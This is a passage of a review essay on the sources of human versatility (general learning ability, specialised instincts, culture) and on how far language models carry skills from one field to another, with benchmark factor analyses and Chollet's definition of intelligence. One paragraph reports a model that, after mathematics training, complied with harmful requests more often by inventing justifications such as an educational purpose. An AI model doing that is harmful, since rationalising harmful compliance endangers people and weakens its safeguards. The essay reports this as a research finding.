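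People may be versatile because they have a general ability to learn that is weaker in other apes. They may instead have more instincts, each suited to a particular problem, which they combine in new ways. Or their versatility may come from culture, because they learn from each other so well that each generation inherits the discoveries of earlier ones. More than one of these explanations could be true.

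### What sailing and smithing have in common

Yudkowsky, the strongest advocate of a general ability, argues that steering a ship and working at an anvil use some of the same abilities, though an ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would see no connection between them. Both jobs require people to correct their movements as they make them, which the cerebellum helps with, and to build long plans out of short, familiar steps, which the cerebral cortex may do. If our ancestors got better at these two things for any reason, their descendants would be better than chimpanzees at sailing, smithing and sword-fighting, even though no ancestor had done any of them.

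Yudkowsky calls this example oversimplified and expects the real list of changes to be longer, but his argument doesn't depend on the details. He argues that people outdo chimpanzees at a huge number of tasks that didn't exist while humans were evolving, so natural selection can't have improved each skill separately. The changes must have been useful for something else, and they could help with all of these tasks only if the tasks share mental subproblems.

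He also thinks people underestimate how much different tasks share, because they can see how the tasks differ but not what the brain does to perform them. Learning about the cerebellum makes sailing and smithing look more alike, so he argues that anyone who expects more such discoveries should already assume that tasks share more than they can see. This argument is less convincing, because neuroscientists have also discovered regions that specialise in faces or language, and it isn't obvious whether the next discoveries will reveal more sharing or more specialisation.

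*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, questions whether generalists can compete with specialists at all. One reader replied that people became programmers and chemical engineers before evolution produced any animal specialised for those jobs. If purpose-built specialists were better than a general mind that learns a specialism, he asked, why hadn't they filled these niches first? One answer is that there was no niche for chemical engineers until people created it. The reader's argument works better for hunting and fishing, where people competed with specialised animals and often won.

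If evolution can improve many abilities together, some species should do better than others at almost everything. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence. One analysis compared 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory test, and a single overall ranking correctly predicted 85% of their placings. Another used reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving each other. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. In both analyses, higher-scoring species tended to have larger brains.

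Unlike g in people, this factor describes differences between species, so it is more relevant to how a species becomes versatile. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that it is a statistical abstraction, not a mental ability. Separate instincts that happened to evolve together could produce the same pattern. Burkart and colleagues reply that insects and fish have sophisticated special skills and very little brain tissue, so a collection of such skills shouldn't need a large brain. They also found that species with higher overall scores did better in separate tests of self-control.

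The evidence is weaker when researchers test individual animals from several species on the same tasks. Two such studies found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the species were too similar and the samples too small, which is plausible but hard to check. The broader comparisons make it likely that evolution sometimes improves many abilities at once, though they can't establish that this happened to our ancestors after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees.

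### Instincts for particular problems

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby think a mind without specialised instincts would hardly learn anything. It would notice too many things and have too many possible responses to each. Animals avoid this by being prepared to learn some lessons and not others. Rats that feel sick after a meal learn to avoid its taste, but they don't learn to avoid a sound they heard while eating. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers. Tooby and Cosmides (2000) conclude that no single procedure could solve every problem our ancestors had to solve to survive and reproduce.

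Cosmides and Tooby (2015) chose reasoning about exchange as their first test, partly because people everywhere trade goods and favours. Exchange is worthwhile only if people can spot cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. To test whether people have a special ability to spot cheats, Cosmides used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. The player sees four cards and must turn over only those that could show that a rule has been broken.

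| Rule | Visible sides | Cards to turn over | People who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other | A, K, 4, 7 | A and 7 | usually fewer than a quarter |
| If a person is drinking beer, they must be over 19 | beer, Coke, 22, 16 | beer and 16 | about three-quarters |

The two puzzles have the same logic. In the first, most people choose the A but forget the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. In the second, they see immediately that they must check what the 16-year-old is drinking.

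Familiarity could explain the difference, since everyone knows about drinking ages. To rule this out, Cosmides invented a tribe for experiments published in 1989. In this tribe, only married men, who have tattooed faces, may eat a prized root called cassava. About three-quarters of people correctly checked the men who were eating cassava and the men without tattoos. When the same rule merely described who eats what, only about a quarter chose correctly.

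She then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava". Logically, only a tattooed man who isn't eating cassava can break this rule. But when cassava was a privilege, most people still checked the men eating it and the men without tattoos, as they would if looking for cheats. Almost no one made this choice when the rule was only a description.

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 for a simpler explanation, that people turn over the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. A rule about drinking ages makes people think of an under-age drinker, and so of the beer and the 16. A rule about vowels makes them think of a vowel paired with an even number. If this is right, people should do well with any rule that brings its exception to mind, whether or not anyone can cheat. Most people did choose the right cards when Sperber and his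 colleagues tested several rules of this kind, such as "if a woman has a child, she has had sex", which makes people think of a virgin mother.

They had a good case, and the two kinds of puzzle also involve different tasks. With vowels, people usually have to find out whether a rule is true, while with drinking ages they assume the rule is in force and look for people breaking it. The best evidence against them comes from a man known as R.M., who had damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social life. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, reported that he solved 70% of puzzles about safety precautions, such as wearing gloves when handling something dangerous, but only 39% of those about exchange. Other people do about equally well on both. Precaution puzzles also bring the exception to mind, so relevance alone doesn't explain the gap, though R.M.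 was only one patient.

Even a proven instinct for catching cheats wouldn't explain how people learn algebra. In another chapter, Cosmides and Tooby argue that flexible intelligence comes from many specialised mechanisms working together, along with others that keep track of facts that are true only temporarily or locally. Other animals also have many instincts, so the mechanisms that coordinate them must explain most of human versatility. If those mechanisms can combine the rest to learn almost any field, they amount to a general ability made from specialised parts.

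### How much players already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know when they play an unfamiliar video game. In the game, a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, collect a key and reach a door. The researchers changed how the game looked but not its underlying structure. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish as quickly as possible.

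| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
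| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced both, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The last version was so frustrating that many people gave up, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Human players did worse in the altered games mostly because they could no longer use their knowledge, rather than because the games were harder to see. Dubey and colleagues checked this by giving smaller versions of the games to a learning program that starts with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its design assumes that they do.

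That knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

These results fit Cosmides and Tooby's view that learners need something to start from, but the experiment can't show whether that starting point comes from instinct or experience. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, which may be partly inborn, but people have to learn that keys open doors. The clues that mattered most were that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike. These are also the clues children use earliest.

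Players who finished the last version still learned quickly compared with the program. In a simpler game, people made about 3,000 inputs in a minute, and at that rate 20 minutes of play would involve roughly 60,000. The program needed about four million to finish that simpler game. People still had some help, because gravity and the arrow keys worked as usual. When the researchers changed those too, they had great difficulty finishing the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

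### Knowledge that no one could work out alone

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd points out that the Central Inuit had raised families in the same region for at least 700 years. Franklin's men were experienced and had a strong reason to work out how to survive, but they didn't know how to make Inuit clothing or hunt seals through the ice.

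Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use examples like this in *The cultural niche* to argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. People in the simplest foraging societies depend on tools and local knowledge that took many generations to develop. Henrich, who makes the case at length in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, thinks our ancestors' great advance was learning to build on what others had learned.

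His best example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years, so someone who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong for a long time. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains, people have to keep up some customs against their own judgment. When Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without these methods, many people who grew it there suffered chronic poisoning.

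Chimpanzees also have traditions that vary from group to group, and they occasionally teach each other. But according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, there is no evidence so far that they have gradually improved any tool beyond three parts. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until fairly recently, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than things other animals make.

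Franklin's disaster is an imperfect test of individual intelligence, since 129 men also needed far more food than a small Inuit camp. Roald Amundsen is a better comparison. He spent two winters in the same area from 1903 with a crew of six, and learned from the local Inuit how to dress in furs and drive dog sleds. His whole party survived the winters there. Amundsen needed the Inuit's knowledge, but he also had to be able to learn, as an adult, a way of life that neither he nor his recent ancestors had practised.

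### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people are cleverer than other apes in general, young children should outdo them in every kind of test, but if people are mainly better at learning from others, children should be ahead only in social tests, at least before school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six.

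The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between cups and choosing the larger of two amounts. For social learning, participants watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves. In the tests of theory of mind, the ability to understand what others see and want, participants had to follow a person's gaze and work out what someone had tried and failed to do.

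| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture, which lead to their other skills. This combines the instinct and culture explanations, because a specialized instinct for learning from others would let people acquire skills for almost any purpose.

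However, much of the contrast between physical and social tasks comes from two tests. One was a single trial in which participants could use a stick to pull in a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children only 23%. Without this trial, the children's average for causality would be 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%. The other test, of social learning, had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead in the social tasks would fall from 38 percentage points to 20. With both tests excluded, the children would have similar leads in causality and social tasks, and none in space or quantities. Herrmann and colleagues noticed part of this pattern and suggested that people may have a special ability to understand hidden causes, including what others are thinking.

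The age difference also makes the equal physical scores less surprising. These toddlers matched chimpanzees about four times their age and had many years of learning ahead of them. The battery mostly measured what participants could already do, but the human advantage that needs explaining is how much people can learn.

Later results raise doubts about what the social tests measure. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs did about as well as apes and monkeys on the battery's social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is over 200 times as large as a mouse lemur's. The great apes did worse on theory of mind than every other species except mouse lemurs. If the social tests measure what made humans unusual, it is odd that chimpanzees have no advantage over lemurs.

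### What each explanation needs from the others

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees with access to human culture don't develop human versatility. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases, but never to speak. A later home-raised chimpanzee, Viki, managed about four words after years of training. Chimpanzees can't easily make the sounds of speech, so speech is partly an unfair test. But apes that learned signs or symbols instead didn't go on to learn subjects such as algebra.

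Nor is imitation enough for most of what people learn from each other. A pupil who copies a worked example in algebra will fail the next question, because the numbers and often the method are different. Knowledge can accumulate only if children are able to learn whatever their elders have discovered, including things no one could have predicted. Henrich's case therefore assumes a wide ability to learn, though people could manage with a much weaker ability to invent. (This difference matters for AI systems that learn from human writing.)

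A general ability can't be the whole explanation either. The human brain has changed little in size since the Stone Age, and a baby born 50,000 years ago could probably have become an aerospace engineer if raised today. Yet nobody landed on the moon until 1969. Accumulated knowledge, and the larger populations and written records that preserve it, must account for nearly all of the difference between what people could do then and now. Special instincts don't explain it, because 50,000 years is too short for many new ones to evolve, and none could have evolved for building rockets.

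Culture might also explain how a general ability evolved. Brains use a lot of energy, and a clever young animal gains nothing until it has turned its ability into useful skills. Burkart and colleagues argue that watching experienced adults makes this much more reliable, so natural selection should favour larger brains in species that learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested the idea by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos, where both live in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. This is what the theory predicts, though the study compared only two species, and they also differ in other ways.

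Social learning may need a minimum of ability before it can build up knowledge. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning can't be reliable among learners with very little capacity, because the others around them don't know enough to be worth copying, and that very capable learners have little need of it. Chimpanzees could be too close to the lower limit for much knowledge to build up. If so, a modest increase in ability could have led to a very large increase in what our ancestors knew.

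People also acquire skills that look like instincts. An experienced reader understands a word at a glance and can hardly avoid reading it, although reading takes years to learn. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules and warn that a skill isn't necessarily an instinct just because it is quick and automatic. The ability to detect cheats that Cosmides and Tooby describe might be inborn, or it might come from a childhood full of rules and bargains. Another reader of the online essay on general intelligence suggested that people have something like a "skill acquisition module", which builds specialised abilities through practice but is not itself good at any field.

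### Are chimpanzees less general or just less intelligent?

Some participants in AI debates think that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. On this view, all mammals constantly predict what they are about to see, hear and feel, and learn from their mistakes. A mouse does this with a brain organized much like ours, so it is also a general intelligence, though a weak one. Similarly, someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but not more general.

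The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what we would expect in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to that size. This is some evidence that human versatility comes from a larger brain rather than a new kind of brain. By Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, an animal that solved every easy task and no hard ones would be perfectly general, but chimpanzees don't fit that description well. They were much better than toddlers at using a stick and much worse at copying a simple solution, so the difference isn't just one of level. If generality instead means how many fields a mind can learn, people are far more general than chimpanzees, whether the cause is a larger brain or a new kind. A larger brain would at least make the change easier to explain, since little new would have had to evolve.

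### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to have people and chimpanzees learn a series of unfamiliar skills, sometimes with a teacher and sometimes alone, and measure how quickly they improve. Dubey and colleagues' game with all its visual clues removed would be a good start, because chimpanzees can learn to use a joystick. If people learned much faster even when alone, a general ability would be the better explanation, but if they were faster only with a teacher, their advantage would lie in learning from others. The test would need to include young children as well as adults, because adults have already learned a great deal from their culture.

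If human versatility comes from special instincts, people should learn some fields much more easily than others that are no more complex, and the easier fields should resemble problems their ancestors faced. More patients like R.M. would also help test this explanation, especially if some had the opposite pattern and could reason about exchange but not about precautions.

Research on other animals could test whether broad ability exists without human culture. Burkart and colleagues propose training animals to solve a problem in one domain and seeing whether those with high scores for general ability are better at applying the solution in another. They knew of no one who had tried this with rodents or primates. They also suggest having one species raise the young of another. If the young pick up their foster parents' skills, those skills can't be instincts, even if they look effortless.

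## Do AI systems carry skill from one field to another?

Researchers can copy a language model, train one copy on mathematics, and then compare the copies in other subjects, which is impossible with people. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Researchers often start with a base model, which has had only this first stage of training, and train it further in one of two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the problems itself, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

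In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't improved as much in other fields, and models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those given supervised training. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using each method.

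| Test | Base model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13% | 52% | 56% |
| Graduate-level science | 43% | 56% | 58% |
| Programming | 30% | 22% | 41% |
| Healthcare questions | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Planning | 11% | 69% | 65% |
| Following exact instructions | 69% | 42% | 70% |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, including three that the table leaves out, whereas brain training in people has an average far-transfer effect close to zero. The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of the largest gain, in planning, wasn't a real improvement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 54% on the same planning benchmark, not 11%, and that reinforcement learning raised this to 66%. Base models haven't learned to answer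 questions in a set format, so the test that gave 11% probably marked many good answers as wrong.

### Gains and losses

Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already trained to follow instructions. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and 40,000 worked solutions for supervised training, then gave both models 14 tests outside mathematics.

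| Model and training | Tests with a higher score | Tests with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen, supervised training | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma, supervised training | 0 | 14 |

After reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, Qwen got worse at using software tools (from 31% to 23%) and Gemma got better (from 43% to 53%). On a set of science questions, Qwen improved and Gemma declined. Several of the other changes are only about a point and could be due to chance. Gemma also learned little mathematics from the training, gaining two points on a standard test where Qwen gained twelve, so it had less to transfer. Qwen's programming improved, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training often made programming worse, though it helped with puzzles.

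Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each question. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but some of them hadn't appeared in the base model's attempts. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a text, while the trained model used a much faster search in 11 of its 16 attempts.

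Their explanation is that training on mathematics makes a model favour the strategies that work in mathematics, and that this preference spreads to similar-looking problems elsewhere. In an idealised version of their theory, where a model always succeeds if it picks a strategy that works,

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{success}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured})}$$

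Suppose a model facing a planning puzzle searches systematically 30% of the time, works backwards 20% of the time and goes with its first guess the other 50%. Suppose mathematics training then makes it stop guessing and use the other two strategies in the same ratio as before. If only systematic search solves the puzzle, the success rate rises from 30% to $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$. If only the first guess works, the success rate falls from 50% to zero. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements, except that the elements are strategies, and carrying a strategy over to a new task can also lower the success rate.

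Much of the improvement comes from choosing better among methods the model already had. With one attempt at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 16% and the trained model 33%. With 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved 90% and the trained model 83%. Similarly, people in the fortress and tumour experiments could often use an analogy once told it was relevant. But the 2024 competition had only 30 problems, and on the 2025 competition the trained model stayed ahead even after 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

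### When imitation transfers

Supervised training looks much worse in these experiments, perhaps because the researchers stopped it too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen base model on about 20,000 worked solutions in mathematics. After one pass through these, the model had improved little outside mathematics and got worse at some things. After eight passes, its score had risen from 38% to 55% in programming and from 44% to 63% in science. Several scores fell before they recovered. Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes. Their model was trained on about 60,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 164,000 for Ren and colleagues, so some of the forgetting they found may have been temporary.

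The solutions also had to show trial and error. When Ren and colleagues trained another copy on the same problems with only the tidy final solutions, its science score rose to just 48%. They then trained on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players add, subtract, multiply and divide a few numbers to reach a target. These solutions contain no science or programming, yet training on them raised the science score from 44% to 53% and the programming score from 38% to 44%. The score for following instructions fell from 64% to 61%.

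This is the clearest case of far transfer in these studies. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. It may also have learned to write more before answering, which gives it more computation for each question. This could explain part of the transfer but not all of it, because the model's answers got shorter as its scores recovered during the mathematics training. The habits weren't enough by themselves either, since a different model that began with weaker reasoning gained less than one point on a standard mathematics test from the same Countdown training.

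They can also transfer in unwanted ways. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the model complied with harmful requests more often. In 67% of its responses to such requests, it complied after generating a justification, such as that the purpose was educational, compared with 6% for the base model.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a comparison that works much like an active control group. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. As with music lessons, much of the benefit of training on mathematics may have little to do with the subject, and may come from any training that gets a base model to use what it knows.

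Even so, the Countdown result favours Yudkowsky's view that very different tasks share mental subproblems. If each field needed only its own methods, an arithmetic game couldn't have helped with graduate-level science. The many losses count against the stronger view that getting better at reasoning in one field makes a mind better at everything.

### One factor in the scores of many models

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In people, the general factor typically accounts for less than half of the variation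 in test scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how this factor has changed, using scores from 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so most of the calculations use far fewer models. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variance on four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, it accounted for only 64%.

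The second figure means very little. The scores of four models can produce at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. A better comparison adds a science test and uses seven models from the first of these periods and seven from the following six months. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to companies building more specialised models. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and when most models do well on a test, their scores differ less and more of the remaining difference is due to chance.

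A strong factor would appear even if a model's skills were completely separate. Imagine a company that builds five programs, one for each of five fields, and sells them together as a single AI. The programs share nothing, but each new version gets more data and computing power for all five. The score in field $i$ is

$$x_i = s + e_i$$

where $s$ depends on the resources that went into that version and $e_i$ is a separate piece of luck or effort in that field. If $s$ varies four times as much as each $e_i$, any two fields correlate at $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. The first component then accounts for $(1 + 4 \times 0.8)/5 = 84\%$ of the variance, although improving one program does nothing for the others.

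Real models do differ greatly in resources. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Krakauer tried to remove the effect of general progress by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance on five tests, down from 90%. However, companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so the release date only roughly indicates a model's resources. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could make their strengths similar for reasons unrelated to any general ability.

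The research group Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of a large set of benchmark scores explains about half of the variance, but notes that either world would produce such a component. A second, much weaker component picks out models that are good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these are versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on programming. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and considers the large sums developers spend on specialised training data stronger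 evidence.

The general factor in AI therefore favours neither view of human generality, for much the same reason that g doesn't. The training experiments are more informative because they change one thing and measure what else changes. Training on Countdown helped with science, so generality isn't purely contingent, but it isn't purely deep either, because mathematics training made Gemma worse at ten of 14 other tests.

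### Uneven abilities

A high correlation between fields doesn't mean that a model is equally good at all of them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares fields by measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it from

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

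where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks $\beta$ is about 0.6.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine benchmarks. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a gap of 100 times, the formula gives these success rates:

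| Time the task takes a person | Software (horizon of 100 minutes) | Using a screen and mouse (horizon of 1 minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 12% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 2% |

The gap may not reflect a difference in reasoning. On one of these benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, and a clever person with blurred vision might have the same trouble. Horizons for computer use were also growing about as fast as the others, though they were roughly two years behind. Self-driving improved much more slowly, but METR's figures for it come from Tesla's driving software, a separate system, so they can't show that any one AI is better in some fields than in others.

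Models have improved a great deal since then. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its software tasks could no longer properly measure the best models. METR still expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Abilities can also be uneven within a field. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If we measure difficulty by human time, this counts against its generality by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' definition, because something besides difficulty determined which tasks it completed.

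In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind with this kind of profile a strange intelligence. It can be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and can combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make. They deny that we can rank all minds on one scale, because we would have to decide how much each task counts and no set of weights is clearly right. Suppose one AI scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for using a computer, while another scores 6 and 5. The first has the higher average if the tasks count equally (6 to 5.5), but the second does if using a computer counts double (5.3 to 5).

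Some rankings are still possible. An AI that scored 10 and 6 would beat both of the others whatever the weights, and a new language model often beats a much older one at nearly everything. The argument is stronger when we compare an AI with a person, since each is far ahead at some tasks. It also explains why an IQ test can mislead us about a machine, since a high score tends to go with other abilities in people but may not in machines. By the same reasoning, one silly mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence.

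Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people's abilities are uneven too. We learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, as the puzzle with vowels and even numbers showed. This unevenness doesn't show up on METR's scale because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The uneven abilities of AI systems therefore give some support to LeCun's complaint that people look general only by human standards, but they don't show that people can learn only a narrow range of fields.

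### What models can teach us about people

A language model can answer questions about contract law, knitting and organic chemistry because people have written about all three. It may have learned each subject separately, from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its breadth could reflect the breadth of its data. People can learn a new trade from a teacher in months. To test whether a model has the same kind of generality, researchers would need to know which fields its training left out, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what these models were trained on.

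Some of the results do apply to people, because they concern the fields and not the learner. If checking for errors and abandoning dead ends help a machine with both arithmetic and science, then some of the same habits are useful in both fields, whoever is studying them. This is consistent with the failure of brain training, because adults in those trials had already spent years at school learning to check their work. A base model checks its work unreliably, so it had more room to improve.

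The breadth of language models also fits Henrich's emphasis on culture, since they learn almost entirely from what people have recorded. But models can learn different amounts from the same material. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen models of different sizes on the same mathematics solutions. The largest improved in many fields, while the smallest, about an eighth of its size, gained little or nothing even in mathematics and mostly learned to write longer answers.

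## Should AI benchmarks measure skills or the ability to learn new ones?

AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They disagree about whether a benchmark should measure what a system can do or how well it learns. A high mark in chemistry, for example, could mean that a language model has read a great deal of chemistry or that it could pick up almost any subject from a short course.

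Whether benchmark designers measure skills or the ability to learn new ones depends partly on what they believe about people. If people can do so many things because they have one general ability to learn, a good test of that ability in a machine should help predict how well the machine will do in untested fields. If people rely on many separate abilities, a short test can't predict this, and researchers have to test the machine in each field they care about.

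### Why Chollet distrusts tests of skill

François Chollet made the best-known case for testing the ability to learn in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His argument also applies to people. Suppose two people get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after three months of evening classes and the other after a childhood in Madrid. They speak Spanish equally well, but the first is probably much better at learning languages.

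Chollet thinks AI benchmarks have this problem in an extreme form, because developers can make a program skilled at a task without making it better at learning new ones. They can write their own knowledge of a game into the program, or have it practise for longer than a human lifetime. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Players who weren't champions still found reliable ways to beat it within days of its release to the public.

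He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill. His formula, slightly simplified, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[ v_T \times \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

where

- $T$ is a task from the range that the tester has chosen;
- $v_T$ is the value the tester places on reaching a certain standard at it;
- $G_T$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning the share of a good solution that the learner can't get just by solving the training examples;
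- $P_T$ is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution that the learner had at the start;
- $E_T$ is experience, the amount of useful new information in the training, on the same scale.

Suppose the training examples supply half of what a task requires, so $G_T$ is 0.5, and two learners each start with a tenth of the solution and end up with the same exam mark. One learns everything useful the first time, so her experience is 0.4 and she scores $0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1$. The other has to go over the same material many times. Information he fails to absorb is still new to him the next time and counts again, so his experience adds up to 2.4 and he scores $0.5/(0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2$.

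Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures them by the length of the shortest program that produces the required output. The formula also doesn't specify which tasks to include. Chollet chooses tasks like those people face, and concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". That phrase is a contradiction in terms, as Goldfeder and colleagues claim, only if "general" has to mean "universal".

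*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. An experienced surgeon may be slow to learn new software and still solve problems that would defeat a quick student, and her patients care about her skill regardless of how she acquired it.

### Puzzles that are hard to revise for

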